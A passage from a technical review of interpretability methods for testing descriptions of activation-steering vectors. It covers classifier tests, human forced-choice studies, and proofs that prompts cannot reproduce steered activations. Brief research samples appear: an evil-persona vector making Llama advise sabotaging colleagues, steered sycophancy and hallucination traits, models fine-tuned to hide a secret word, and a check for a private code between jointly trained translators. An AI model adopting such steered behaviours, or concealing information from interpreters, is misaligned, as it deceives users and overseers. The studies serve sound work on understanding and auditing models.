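A good classifier needs very little to go on. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to tell which language model had written an answer. With five well-known chat models, including ChatGPT and Claude, the classifier was right 97.1% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. They then removed possible cues one by one. These are the results for four smaller models (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral), where guessing would give 25%:

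| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 96.3% |
| Answers limited to one paragraph of at most 100 words | 93.0% |
| Answers in plain text, without lists or bold type | 91.4% |
| Answers translated into Chinese by another model | 92.7% |
| Answers paraphrased by another model | 92.2% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with all other text replaced by "xxx" | 77.7% |
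| Answers summarized by another model | 57.5% |
| Letters in random order | 38.6% |

Removing any one cue hardly lowered the accuracy, because the others remained. Word order mattered little, so most of the information was in which words the models used and how often. But paraphrasing and translation, which change the words, also left the accuracy above 90%, so the content must have differed too. The first token alone gave an accuracy of around 50%.

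Those were different models, whereas a round trip compares one model under two conditions, which should be harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues ran one experiment on a single model, although they did not compare steering with prompting. They generated answers from Llama-3.1-8B with four sampling methods and trained a classifier to tell each pair of methods apart. Accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 59.6% and was highest for always picking the most probable token against ordinary random sampling.

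They describe these results as only marginally better than chance, and the margin is indeed small. But if they used 1,000 test answers per method, as they did for their main experiments, 59.6% is more than eight standard deviations above 50%, so the difference is real. In a round trip, an accuracy of 59% could therefore come entirely from a difference in sampling settings, even if nothing is wrong with the description.

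The table also suggests how to control for length and formatting, which matter because a classifier that relies only on bullet points reveals little about a vector for sycophancy. Sun and colleagues controlled both by adding an instruction to the prompt. In a round trip, that instruction could interfere with the description prompt, so it's safer to edit the finished texts by stripping the formatting and cutting both answers to the same number of tokens. It's also useful to compare the full-text classifier with one given only the answer's length. If the length-only classifier reaches 68% and the full-text classifier reaches 70%, length accounts for most of the latter's success.

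A control can also remove the trait being tested, as a length cap does for a brevity vector. The tester should report accuracy with and without each control and say which cues belong to the described trait.

### Turning a classifier's success into words

An accuracy of 85% is a reason to revise a description, but it doesn't show what to change. The easiest way to find out is to use a classifier that people can inspect. Sun and colleagues trained one on the frequencies of single words and pairs of words, and it still identified which of the five chat models had written a text 85.5% of the time. The words and pairs with the largest weights are each model's characteristic phrases. For ChatGPT these included "certainly", "such as" and "overall", and for Claude "according to" and "based on". In a round trip, a large weight on "sorry" for the steered outputs would suggest that the description had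 left out a tendency to apologize.

Word lists don't help much when texts differ in tone or subject. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) sets a more general task of finding a statement in ordinary language, such as "is military-related", that is true of more texts in one set than in the other. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) adds a goal written by the user, and judges each statement on its truth and its relevance to that goal. A system given the goal was correct 12% more often on one benchmark, and proposed relevant differences 31% more often on another, than a system without it. For a round trip, a suitable goal might be to find differences in manner and ignore differences in subject.

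*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) combines this approach with a classifier. It compares two models' answers to the same prompts, and a tester could use it on steered and prompted outputs with little change. GPT-4o reads small batches of paired answers and proposes scales on which they differ, such as one from formal to friendly. Two other language models then judge which answer in each new pair is higher on the scale. They record 1 if it is the first model's answer, −1 if it is the second's, and 0 for a tie. Each judge compares every pair in both orders, and a verdict that depends on the order counts as a tie.

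Dunlap and colleagues keep a scale only if it passes two checks. The judges have to agree with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.2, since a difference that two judges can't agree on is not well defined. The average score also has to reach 0.05. For example, if the steered answer is blunter in 55 of 100 pairs, the prompted one in 15, and the rest are ties, the average is $(55-15)/100=0.40$. Dunlap and colleagues then use the scores on all the remaining scales to predict which answer came from which model. They show GPT-4o the pairs they predicted incorrectly, ask for new scales and repeat the process.

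On conversations with Llama-3-70B and GPT-4, the resulting scales identified the models 80% of the time. Llama's answers were friendlier, funnier and more controversial than GPT-4's. Every scale that contributes to the prediction has a name, so a tester would know what to consider adding to the description. The tester should then check the revised description on fresh questions, because the search that produced the scales used the original ones.

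Average scores can hide differences between steered and prompted text. If a vector makes answers blunter on half the questions and gentler on the other half, while the prompt leaves them all in between, the differences in bluntness cancel out and the method drops that scale. Braun and colleagues often found reversed effects, so a tester should also look at the scores separately for different kinds of question.

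The method can also miss differences that a model has trouble detecting. Dunlap and colleagues compared its findings on human and ChatGPT answers with ten differences from an earlier study with 200 human annotators. It found most of them, including that ChatGPT was more formal and that people told more personal anecdotes. It missed that ChatGPT sometimes made up facts and that people were more willing to stray from the literal question. If steering made a model invent facts in the same confident style as before, the method might well miss the change.

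### Asking people

A description is usually meant for human readers, so it matters which differences they notice. The simplest experiment for measuring this is two-alternative forced choice. On each trial, a person sees a steered answer and a prompted answer to the same question, in random left-right order, and has to pick the steered one. Somebody who sees no difference will be right half the time on average. There is no "can't tell" option, because cautious people could use it more often than confident ones.

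People first need to learn what steered text looks like. The experimenter can show them labeled pairs for practice, tell them after each guess whether they were right, and then test them on new questions. Giving them the description alone would not help, because both answers are supposed to fit it. With too little practice, people may do badly because they don't know what to look for, and the experimenter could mistake their poor scores for a good match between steered and prompted text.

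Psychologists often convert the result into a measure called $d'$ ("d-prime"). It assumes that each answer gives the person an impression of how "steered" it seems, and that these impressions follow two normal distributions with equal spread, one for each kind of text. $d'$ is the distance between the two means, in standard deviations. (Braun and colleagues used the same index to measure how well a vector's direction separated activations with a behavior from those without it.) In a forced choice between two answers, the person picks the one with the stronger impression, so the proportion correct is

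$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

A score of 76% correct therefore means a $d'$ of about 1. Judging one answer at a time is harder than comparing two, so with the same $d'$, a person with no bias toward either label who judges single answers would be right only 69% of the time. The 80% from Dunlap and colleagues comes from pairs, while the classifiers of Sun and colleagues were given one text at a time, so the figures would not be directly comparable even if the models were the same.

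The power formula from Lopez-Paz and Oquab also gives the number of trials, because a person making forced choices is in effect a classifier with a chance level of 50%. For a two-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

| True proportion correct | $d'$ | Independent trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.18 | 783 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 194 |
| 70% | 0.74 | 47 |
| 76% | 1.00 | 27 |

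Detecting an accuracy half as far from chance takes about four times as many trials. A study with 50 trials could easily miss a difference that people identify correctly 60% of the time, so finding no significant difference would provide almost no support for a description. Even with 194 trials, a result of exactly 50% has a margin of error of about seven points, so people's true accuracy could still be 57%. To claim a match, the experimenter should decide beforehand what accuracy would be low enough, say 55%, and collect enough trials to rule out anything higher.

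These figures assume that the trials are independent, which is rarely true because some people are better at the task and some pairs of answers are easier. If each person judges $m$ pairs and the results within a person have a correlation of $\rho$, the required number of trials grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With 20 pairs per person and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1.95, and 194 trials become about 380. Showing everyone the same 20 pairs is worse, because an answer with an obvious flaw would be counted once for every person. It's better to use many questions and show each pair to only a few people.

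Comparing how accurately people and classifiers tell steered from prompted text can suggest how the texts differ. If a classifier is right 90% of the time and people are right 51% of the time, the remaining differences are probably ones readers don't notice, such as slightly different rates of common words. The description used as the prompt may then be good enough for someone who wants to know what to expect from a steered model. If people do better than the classifier, the classifier probably had too little training data or could not detect something people understood, such as a false claim.

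Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, also compared prompts and vectors using human judgments, but they measured how closely models' judgments of similarity matched people's. People and models saw one of 46 roundish objects (25 artifacts and 21 fruits and vegetables) and chose which of two others was more similar to it, either in size or in kind. The researchers used prompts and several kinds of vector to direct three models toward size or kind. To compare the choices, they built a map for each model, with similar objects close together, and measured how well it matched the map from human choices.

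Prompting produced more correct answers than the vectors did for both size and kind. The prompted maps were also closer to the human ones for kind, but not clearly so for size. On Gemma-2-27B, the prompted map for kind correlated with the human one at 0.82, and the map from a difference-of-means vector at 0.66. A neutral prompt without steering gave 0.72, so the vector brought the model no closer to human judgments of kind.

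These results measure alignment with people, so they don't show whether anyone could tell steered choices from prompted ones. Two models could match the human map equally well but make quite different mistakes, for instance if one misplaced the fruit and the other the balls. Studdiford and colleagues compared every map with the human one, but the same data would also allow a direct comparison of the steered and prompted maps. That would be closer to a round trip, because it would test whether the instruction "in terms of size" reproduces the choices that the size vector produces.

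## Whether any prompt can reproduce a steered model

The tests so far assume that some prompt could make the unsteered model behave like the steered one. Mishra and colleagues give a reason to doubt this by proving that almost surely no prompt reproduces steered activations exactly. In places they state the result more broadly, as if it also ruled out reproducing the steered model's behavior. But a round-trip test compares texts, so the proof matters for descriptions only to the extent that different activations lead to different texts.

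### Why prompts miss steered activations

A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a model accepts prompts only up to a maximum length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, though enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ prompts of ten tokens. At a given layer, each token of each prompt has one activation, so the activations from all possible prompts are isolated points in a space with one dimension for each entry of an activation. Steering moves an activation off its point, and the result will almost certainly not land exactly on another.

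To turn this intuition into a proof, Mishra and colleagues build on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), which shows that two different prompts almost never give the same last-token activation. The proof depends on real-analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, $x^2-1$ is zero only at 1 and −1, and a number drawn from a normal distribution has probability zero of being either one.

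If a network uses smooth functions such as GELU between its layers, its activations are real-analytic functions of its weights. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their activations is then real-analytic too. To prove that this distance is almost never zero, it's enough to find one choice of weights for which it isn't. A model with randomly drawn initial weights therefore gives the two prompts different activations with probability one. A finite number of ordinary training steps preserves this, because the steps are also real-analytic and almost never move random weights onto a set with no volume. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) extends the argument from one pair of prompts to any finite set of them.

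### The three theorems

For steering, Mishra and colleagues define a collision function,

$$g=\big\lVert h'_k-(\tilde h_i+v)\big\rVert^2.$$

Here $h'_k$ is the unsteered activation at token $k$ of some candidate prompt. $\tilde h_i$ is the activation that the steered model computes at token $i$ of the original prompt, just before it adds the vector $v$ there. The function is zero exactly when the candidate prompt reproduces the steered activation. (The steering coefficient is 1 here, because any other value can be absorbed into $v$.)

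Theorem 4.2 covers a vector drawn at random, independently of the model. If $v$ is zero, $g$ is the squared distance between the activations of two prompts, which is nonzero for some choice of weights. Since $g$ is not identically zero, it is zero only on a set of measure zero.

Theorem 4.4 accounts for the fact that real steering vectors come from the model itself. A difference-of-means vector is computed by adding and subtracting activations, so once the experimenter has chosen the texts, both the vector and $g$ are real-analytic functions of the weights. The proof then needs only weights for which $g$ is not zero, and Mishra and colleagues construct them by hand. In the simplest case, they set all weights to zero except those that encode a token's position, so an activation identifies only that position. A collision would then require every text in the first set to end at position $k$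 and every text in the second to end at position $i$. They rule this out by assuming that the texts vary in length.

They also assume that no position has the same token in every text of a set, which they consider true of all practical sets. But chat models put the same formatting tokens around every request, so the texts often share their first and last tokens. Breaking the assumption in this way is probably harmless. In the part of the proof that compares last tokens, for instance, the construction fails only if all the texts in one set end in one particular token and all those in the other end in a different one, whereas shared formatting makes both sets end in the same token.

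Theorem 4.5 deals with a vector chosen to cause a collision. Subtracting the steered activation from the target gives such a vector. The two activations then agree at that token, but they almost surely differ at the next. A prompt could match the steered model through a whole answer only if an event of probability zero happened at every token.

All three theorems concern exact equality between real numbers. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so collisions are possible, and Nikolaou and colleagues point out that someone could force them with coarse rounding or functions that aren't smooth. Collisions seem very rare in practice. In a large set of prompts, the smallest distances between last-token activations in GPT-2 and Gemma-3 models were far above $10^{-6}$, the threshold for counting a collision.

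### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts on three small models: Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Gemma-3-1B-it and Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They used two steering vectors, one of which gives the model an evil persona, and ten test prompts for each. When asked how to get ahead in a career quickly, the unsteered Llama recommended clear goals, skills and a strong network. With the evil persona vector, it advised the user not to waste time on mediocre people and not to hesitate to sabotage others.

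The first search used SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries tokens from the vocabulary at the first position until one gives the recorded activation, then keeps that token and moves on to the next position. SipIt recovered the original prompts from the unsteered activations on all three models. With the steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt, because even the nearest token's activation was far from the steered one.

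The set-up made this failure almost inevitable. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so it has one possible value for each token in the vocabulary, and steering had moved the recorded activation away from all of them. The search also only covers prompts of the same length as the original, so it would never have tried a longer description prompt, such as "Answer as an evil character" followed by the question.

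Mishra and colleagues then took the nearest token at each position, however far away it was. This usually recovered the original prompt, even at high coefficients, and the model answered it as it normally would. The career question, for example, came back unchanged and got the same ordinary advice. This shows that the vector doesn't make one word look like another to the model. The result is only weak evidence about descriptions, which add words rather than replace them.

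A third experiment, which used the researchers' other vector, allowed extra text. The researchers filled the context with up to 64 example requests and their steered answers, followed by a test question and its steered answer. They then measured how far the activations at the test question and answer were from the steered activations at the same tokens. On Llama, the distance was smallest with no examples and grew as they added more, even though the model's own answers became more like the steered ones. On the other two models and a 4-bit version of Llama, the distance did not fall either, though the paper calls the increase "rather flat".

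The researchers conclude that examples and vectors reach a similar result by different means. That is likely, but the growing distance is weak evidence for it. Sixty-four examples change the activations for many reasons unrelated to the trait, such as the subjects they cover and how much later the question appears in the context. Running the test with 64 examples unrelated to the trait would show how much of the distance comes from these other factors.

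Two preliminary experiments by the same researchers bear more directly on behavior. In one, they put a steered answer in the prompt and told Llama to copy it. The model reproduced it word for word, but the activations at those words still didn't match the steered ones. In the other, they added up to 15 artificial tokens before the prompt and optimized them to reproduce the steered text. This failed, even though such tokens can take values that no real token has. The second result suggests that some steered texts are hard to produce through the context, although a failed optimization can't prove that no solution exists.

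### From activations to behavior

The prompts "Be brief" and "Keep it short" can have nearly the same effect on a model's behavior, even though they almost surely give different activations, by the same result of Nikolaou and colleagues that the steering theorems build on. If reproducing a behavior required identical activations, no prompt could reproduce the behavior of any other prompt.

The problem is even clearer for very small vectors, because the theorems apply to vectors of any length, including those too short to have a visible effect. Suppose a vector produces a KL divergence of 0.01 nats per token between steered and unsteered outputs. The divergence grows with the square of a small vector's length, so a vector one hundredth as long produces about 0.000001 nats per token, or 0.0002 nats over a 200-token answer. By Pinsker's inequality, no classifier could then tell steered from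 unsteered answers with more than 50.5% accuracy. No prompt matches the activations this vector produces, yet the model behaves almost identically without steering or a description prompt.

The theorems therefore rule out identical activations but not similar behavior. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work whether a prompt could come close to a steered activation. Counting prompts doesn't settle this. A grid with ten points along each of 2,048 dimensions has $10^{2048}$ points, roughly the number of possible prompts of 410 tokens. If the activations of those prompts filled the space evenly, one of them would be fairly close to almost any steered activation. But they surely don't fill it evenly, and nobody knows how large the gaps are near the activations that matter.

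Useful steering vectors can move a model's activations far from their usual values. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared steering with a prompt that produces the same answers. They had a Qwen model put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model translate English into Spanish. Each prompt had ten worked examples of the task, followed by a new question. The correct version gave every example its right answer, while the shuffled version swapped answers between examples, so that "dog" might be paired with "gato", the Spanish for "cat".

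For each task, the researchers built a steering vector from 45 correct prompts and added it to the last token of 64 new shuffled prompts. They measured how much this raised the log probability of the right answer relative to an alternative. They expressed this gain as a percentage of the gain from copying the last token's activations from the correct prompt into the chosen layer and every later one.

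| Change to the last token at the chosen layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |
| Steering vector shortened to the size of the prompt's own change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Activation copied from the correct prompt, at this layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |

Replacing the shuffled examples with correct ones moved the activation at that layer by a median of 2.74 units in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The full-strength vectors moved it by 210.80 and 20.22 units, 77 and 26 times as far. So the steered activations were far from those of the correct prompt, yet they pushed the model toward the same answers. In the last row of the table, the token had exactly the activation that the correct prompt gives it, but the answer hardly changed, presumably because the later layers still attended to the shuffled examples.

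These results come from one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, so the multiples of 77 and 26 may not be typical. But the results show that whether activations match at one layer is a poor guide to what the model will write. Mishra and colleagues can therefore be right about activations without contradicting Bigelow and colleagues, whose formula treats examples and vectors as interchangeable. That formula predicts how likely an answer is, and it can be accurate even if the activations behind the answer are quite different.

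### What a prompt does to the activations

A prompt and a vector also differ in how they distribute their effect over the text. It is easy to see why Zhu and Zhu could match an added prompt token at a single attention head by changing one existing token. The head gives each earlier token a weight and outputs a weighted average of what the tokens contribute, known as their values. Suppose that the last token of the request has weight $a_n$ and value $u_n$, and the added prompt token has weight $a_p$ and value $u_p$. One token can replace both if its weight and value are

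$$a=a_n+a_p,\qquad u=\frac{a_nu_n+a_pu_p}{a_n+a_p}.$$

The required change exists as long as the token's weight can vary without affecting its value, which is the mild condition in the theorem.

This doesn't conflict with the result of Mishra and colleagues. Zhu and Zhu start with a prompt and construct a vector, which can take any value, while Mishra and colleagues start with a vector and look for a prompt, which can reach only isolated points. The formula also shows why the match is fragile. The weights depend on which later token is reading the context, so a token that pays more attention to the prompt needs a different mixture. (With one prompt token and one steered token, the match does survive most changes in the reading token, and only one or two directions of change break it.)

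Heyman and Vandeputte, who ran a model over the same answer with and without a steering prompt, describe the prompt's effect across the whole model. If $h_i$ is the activation at token $i$ without the prompt, the activation with it is

$$h_i^{\text{prompt}}=h_i+\Delta_i.$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the difference that the prompt makes. Ordinary steering adds the same $\alpha v$ at every token, so it could imitate the prompt exactly only if $\Delta_i$ had the same direction and length at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte consider a constant direction plausible because there is evidence that models represent many traits as directions. But the length varies from token to token. For sycophancy, the prompt had its strongest effects at the ends of sentences and at points where an answer could turn toward flattery or away from it. In some layers the prompt contributed almost nothing beyond the first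 few tokens of the question.

A constant vector can miss most of a prompt's effect even when its direction is exactly right. Suppose, as an invented example, that a prompt moves four successive tokens by 4, 0, 0 and 0 units along some direction. The closest constant shift, in squared distance, is the average, 1. It leaves errors of 3, −1, −1 and −1, whose squares add up to 12, compared with 16 for no steering. By this measure, the best constant vector accounts for only a quarter of the prompt's effect.

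### Replacing a prompt with a variable vector

To imitate prompts more closely, Heyman and Vandeputte let the strength vary from token to token. Their Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR) models compute

$$h_i+\alpha\,\lambda(h_i)\,v,\qquad \lambda(h_i)=\max(0,\;w\cdot h_i+b).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ still sets the overall strength, and $\lambda(h_i)$ determines how much of it each token gets. This amount depends on $h_i$ because a token receives information from the prompt through attention, and how much it receives depends on its own activation.

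The researchers generate answers with steering prompts and discard those that are incoherent or don't show the trait. They then train $v$, $w$ and $b$ either to bring the PSR model's activations as close as possible to the prompted ones, or to make the prompted answers as probable as possible without constraining the activations. A PSR model can act at a single layer or at every layer, with a separate $v$, $w$ and $b$ for each.

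The table below shows how strongly, on average, the answers expressed three personality traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) on a scale from 0 to 100. For each method, the researchers adjusted $\alpha$ until the answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. They trained the methods in every row except the first and last to match the prompted activations.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
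|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

When steering was applied at one layer, varying the strength raised the score by 9 to 25 points. Steering at every layer raised it by more, and varying the strength then made little difference. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that the later layers move the effect of a constant vector to suitable tokens by themselves. If so, a constant coefficient is less of an obstacle to matching a prompt than the four-token example implies, at least when the vectors are applied at every layer.

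On AxBench, the every-layer PSR model, which is designed to imitate prompts, scored 0.871 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B. Prompting scored 0.731 and 1.075, and difference-of-means vectors only 0.178 and 0.322. The PSR model's answers still differed noticeably from the prompted ones. They expressed the concepts more strongly but were less relevant to the request, with a relevance score of 1.43 on the smaller model, compared with 1.76 for prompting.

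The researchers also checked how closely each method reproduced the prompt's effect inside the model. They divided the size of the error by the size of the prompt's own effect, so 0 means a perfect imitation and 1 means no better than not steering. For sycophancy on Llama-3.2-3B, the single-layer methods scored above 1 in the layer where they were applied, which means they made the activations there less like the prompted ones than no steering would have. The error fell below 1 in later layers.

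For comparison, Heyman and Vandeputte measured the error between different prompts for the same trait. From layer 10 onward, the every-layer PSR model was closer to the prompt than equivalent prompts were to each other. This comparison helps interpret the distances reported by Mishra and colleagues. If two good instructions for sycophancy already produce considerably different activations, a difference between a steered and a prompted activation is evidence of a missing trait only if it is larger than the difference between the two instructions.

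### Prompts that one direction can't imitate

PSR models assume that a prompt pushes the activations at a given layer in a single direction. That assumption fails for many of the format instructions in IFEval, a benchmark that checks with a program whether answers follow instructions. Here are the percentages of instructions followed, using PSR models that act at every layer:

| Condition | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
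|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| PSR trained to match activations | 48.8 | 61.2 | 54.1 | 71.3 |
| PSR trained to match text | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

The PSR models trained to match activations scored 6 to 24 points below the prompt on all four models. For several types of instruction, the error hardly fell during training, which suggests that no single direction could capture the prompt's effect. Part of the problem is that five types of instruction contain a detail that varies, such as whether to write two sections or three, and one vector for all the cases can't specify that detail. But even when the researchers left those types out, these PSR models still scored below the prompt on all four models.

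PSR models trained on the text alone did better, beating the prompt on three of the four models with the five types left out. Matching the behavior was easier without also trying to match the activations, which is further evidence that it's possible to match one without the other. Heyman and Vandeputte note that their method so far handles only single instructions, not full system prompts, so it can't show how well vectors would imitate the long, detailed prompts that a thorough description might produce.

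### What a correct description will leave unmatched

Even a perfect description won't reproduce the exact activations, so a mismatch there is no reason to revise the description. We should also expect some difference in the text, and measurements by Heyman and Vandeputte suggest where. If the description is "flatters the user", for instance, the prompted model should flatter mainly where an answer could plausibly be flattering or not, while the steered model might also call an oven "wonderful" in the middle of a recipe.

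If the description is correct, the divergence between steered and prompted outputs should therefore be small at the branching points, with most of the remaining divergence spread in small amounts across ordinary words. A large divergence at the branching points would suggest that the description left something out. This prediction may fail if the later layers redistribute the vector's effect. A tester could check it by plotting the divergence at each token for a vector whose correct description is already known.

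Applying the vector more briefly should reduce the mismatch. Zhu and Zhu steered only the last token of the prompt, or five tokens starting there, on four models and five tasks. Like a prompt, a vector applied this way influences the rest of the answer only through the context. It could still change how a model formatted its final answer to a math problem, long after the steering had stopped. A description should be easier to test under these conditions, but it would have to describe the briefly steered outputs, which may differ from those of a model steered throughout.

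Prompts can also be more precise than vectors. If someone builds a vector from requests for two, three or four sections, the steered model may simply divide its answers into sections more often. "Uses several sections" would be a correct description, but a model prompted with it might use several sections every time, while the steered model did so only sometimes. Matching the strength would reduce this difference, though probably not remove it.

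None of these studies gives a general figure for how much mismatch to allow, because the amount depends on the model, the layer and the behavior. A known-instruction control can provide a figure for a particular set-up. If the correct instruction leaves 30% of the divergence unexplained for a known vector, then a description that leaves 35% unexplained for an unknown vector at the same layer and strength is about as good as the test can show.

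## Rebuilding the activation from the description

The tests so far judge a description by what the model writes when prompted with it. Another round-trip test compares activations rather than the model's behavior. One model translates an activation into words, a second translates the words back into an activation, and researchers measure how close the result is to the original. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained such pairs of translators for several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 from their employer, Anthropic. They designed the system to read what a model represents while it processes text, but a researcher can also give it a steering vector.

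### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. In a natural language autoencoder, the code is an English text (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). The part that writes the text and the part that rebuilds the input from it both start as copies of the model under study.

The first half, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. The rescaled activation replaces the embedding of a placeholder token in that prompt. The verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs, which this report calls a verbalization to distinguish them from a description of a steering vector. The reconstructor reads only this text. It has the model's layers up to the one the activation came from, and it applies a learned matrix and a fixed offset to its own activation at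 the last token to estimate the original activation.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never seen a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave the models a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 write what a model might be "thinking about" at each cut. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

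They then trained the two together to minimize the reconstruction error,

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(h)}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^{2},$$

where $V$ is the verbalizer, $z$ is a text it writes for the activation $h$, and $R$ is the reconstructor. At each step, reinforcement learning makes the texts with smaller errors more probable, while the reconstructor learns to do better on those same texts. A KL penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers slid into garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

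The objective $\mathcal{L}$ does not measure whether a verbalization is true, so a false statement scores as well as a true one if the reconstructor can reconstruct the same activation from it.

### The fraction of variance explained

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the quality of reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^{2}}.$$

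Here $\bar h$ is the mean activation. An FVE of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and an FVE of 0 means one no better than always guessing the mean. The formula resembles the fraction of KL divergence recovered, with the mean activation as the baseline instead of the unsteered model. Because FVE uses squared distances, an FVE of 0.75 still leaves an error about half as long as the typical distance from the mean.

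The warm start usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

Because the two halves train together, they could develop a private code, similar to the machine-only synonyms that Hewitt and colleagues found. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the verbalizations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning. It fell much more when they condensed a verbalization to two or three sentences or removed its contradictions. They expected this, since both changes remove information, but it means that a short description such as "gives short answers" may also produce a low FVE.

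### Why a steering vector is a harder case

Published FVE values are for whole activations, and a steering vector is a difference between activations, so a verbalization can have a high FVE without describing the vector. Suppose someone runs the round trip on steered activations, $h+\alpha v$, and the steering accounts for 10% of their average squared distance from the mean. A verbalization that captured everything except the steering would have an FVE of 0.9, which is higher than the finished systems usually reach.

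The tester could instead reconstruct the activations with and without the property and subtract. If the reconstructions have errors $e^{+}$ and $e^{-}$, the result is

$$(h^{+}+e^{+})-(h^{-}+e^{-})=(h^{+}-h^{-})+(e^{+}-e^{-}).$$

At an FVE of 0.75, each error has an average squared length of 0.25. If the two errors are unrelated, their combined squared length averages 0.5, five times that of the difference itself. Similar errors would cancel. Averaging over 100 pairs would shrink the unrelated part to 0.005. The remaining error would mainly be mistakes that recur in every pair, such as never mentioning bluntness, but the result would depend on 200 verbalizations instead of one description.

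The most direct approach is to give the verbalizer the vector itself. Blasi Núñez and colleagues point out that differences between activations are probably unfamiliar input, because they lack the component that all of a model's activations share. The verbalizer also gets no information about the vector's length, since the system rescales every input to the same length. It would receive the same input for the brevity vector of Stolfo and colleagues at a coefficient of 10 as at 40.

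Rescaling also affects the FVE. For two vectors of length one, the squared error is $2(1-\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, and the variance in the denominator is $1-\lVert\bar h\rVert^{2}$, where $\bar h$ is the mean of the rescaled activations. If that mean has length 0.8, a cosine of 0.9 gives an FVE of $1-0.2/0.36\approx0.44$. For a varied collection of steering vectors whose mean is close to zero, the same cosine would give about 0.80. Reporting the cosine for a steering vector is therefore safer than comparing its FVE with published values.

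### Verbalizing differences and injected vectors

Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested whether verbalizations reflect arithmetic on activations, using word analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They added the activations for "king" and "woman", subtracted the one for "man", and checked whether the verbalization of the result included "queen". They did this for about 30,000 combinations on four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

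When the researchers took activations at the word itself, which they call the probe word, the target appeared in 80–87% of samples and the subtracted word almost never appeared. The added word in the position of "king" appeared in 27–34% of samples, and the one in the position of "woman" in 45–78%. A single added word might be enough to produce the target, as "Baghdad" might bring up "Iraq" without any arithmetic, so the researchers also kept only the analogies in which that word alone never produced the target. The rate was still 77–82%.

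This is good evidence that verbalizers can read combined activations, but a steering vector computed as a difference of means lacks the component that all activations share, because the subtraction cancels it. The analogies keep that component because they add two activations and subtract only one.

Their experiment on models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word is a closer comparison. They ran the same prompt through a fine-tuned model and its original, subtracted the activations and verbalized the difference. The results depended heavily on the token position, and some words, especially "book", came up regardless of the secret. On Qwen2.5-7B, an average of 9.2% of verbalizations included the right word, across seven secret words held out for testing. Further training on differences, with a bonus for naming the right word, raised this to 35.8%. On Gemma-3-12B the gain was smaller, from 5.9%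 to 10.0%.

The style of the verbalizations also makes them hard to use as description prompts. One verbalization, for a model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, began with "Blog-style article tone" and mentioned the advice only in passing. A model prompted with that text might just write a blog post.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested steering vectors directly. They built difference-of-means vectors for 58 concepts, each from 64 pairs of passages, and added them to every token of 48 documents at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B. The verbalizer then read the activations at layer 24, and another model judged whether the concept was noticeably present in the verbalization. (They excluded the vector for xylophones, because it didn't make the model talk about xylophones.)

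The verbalizer in this test reads the document and the vector together, after twelve further layers have processed both. It mentioned the concept more reliably when given activations from layer 12 or 18, even though it was trained on layer 24. A version trained to read activations from 28 layers at once was also more sensitive to the injected concepts.

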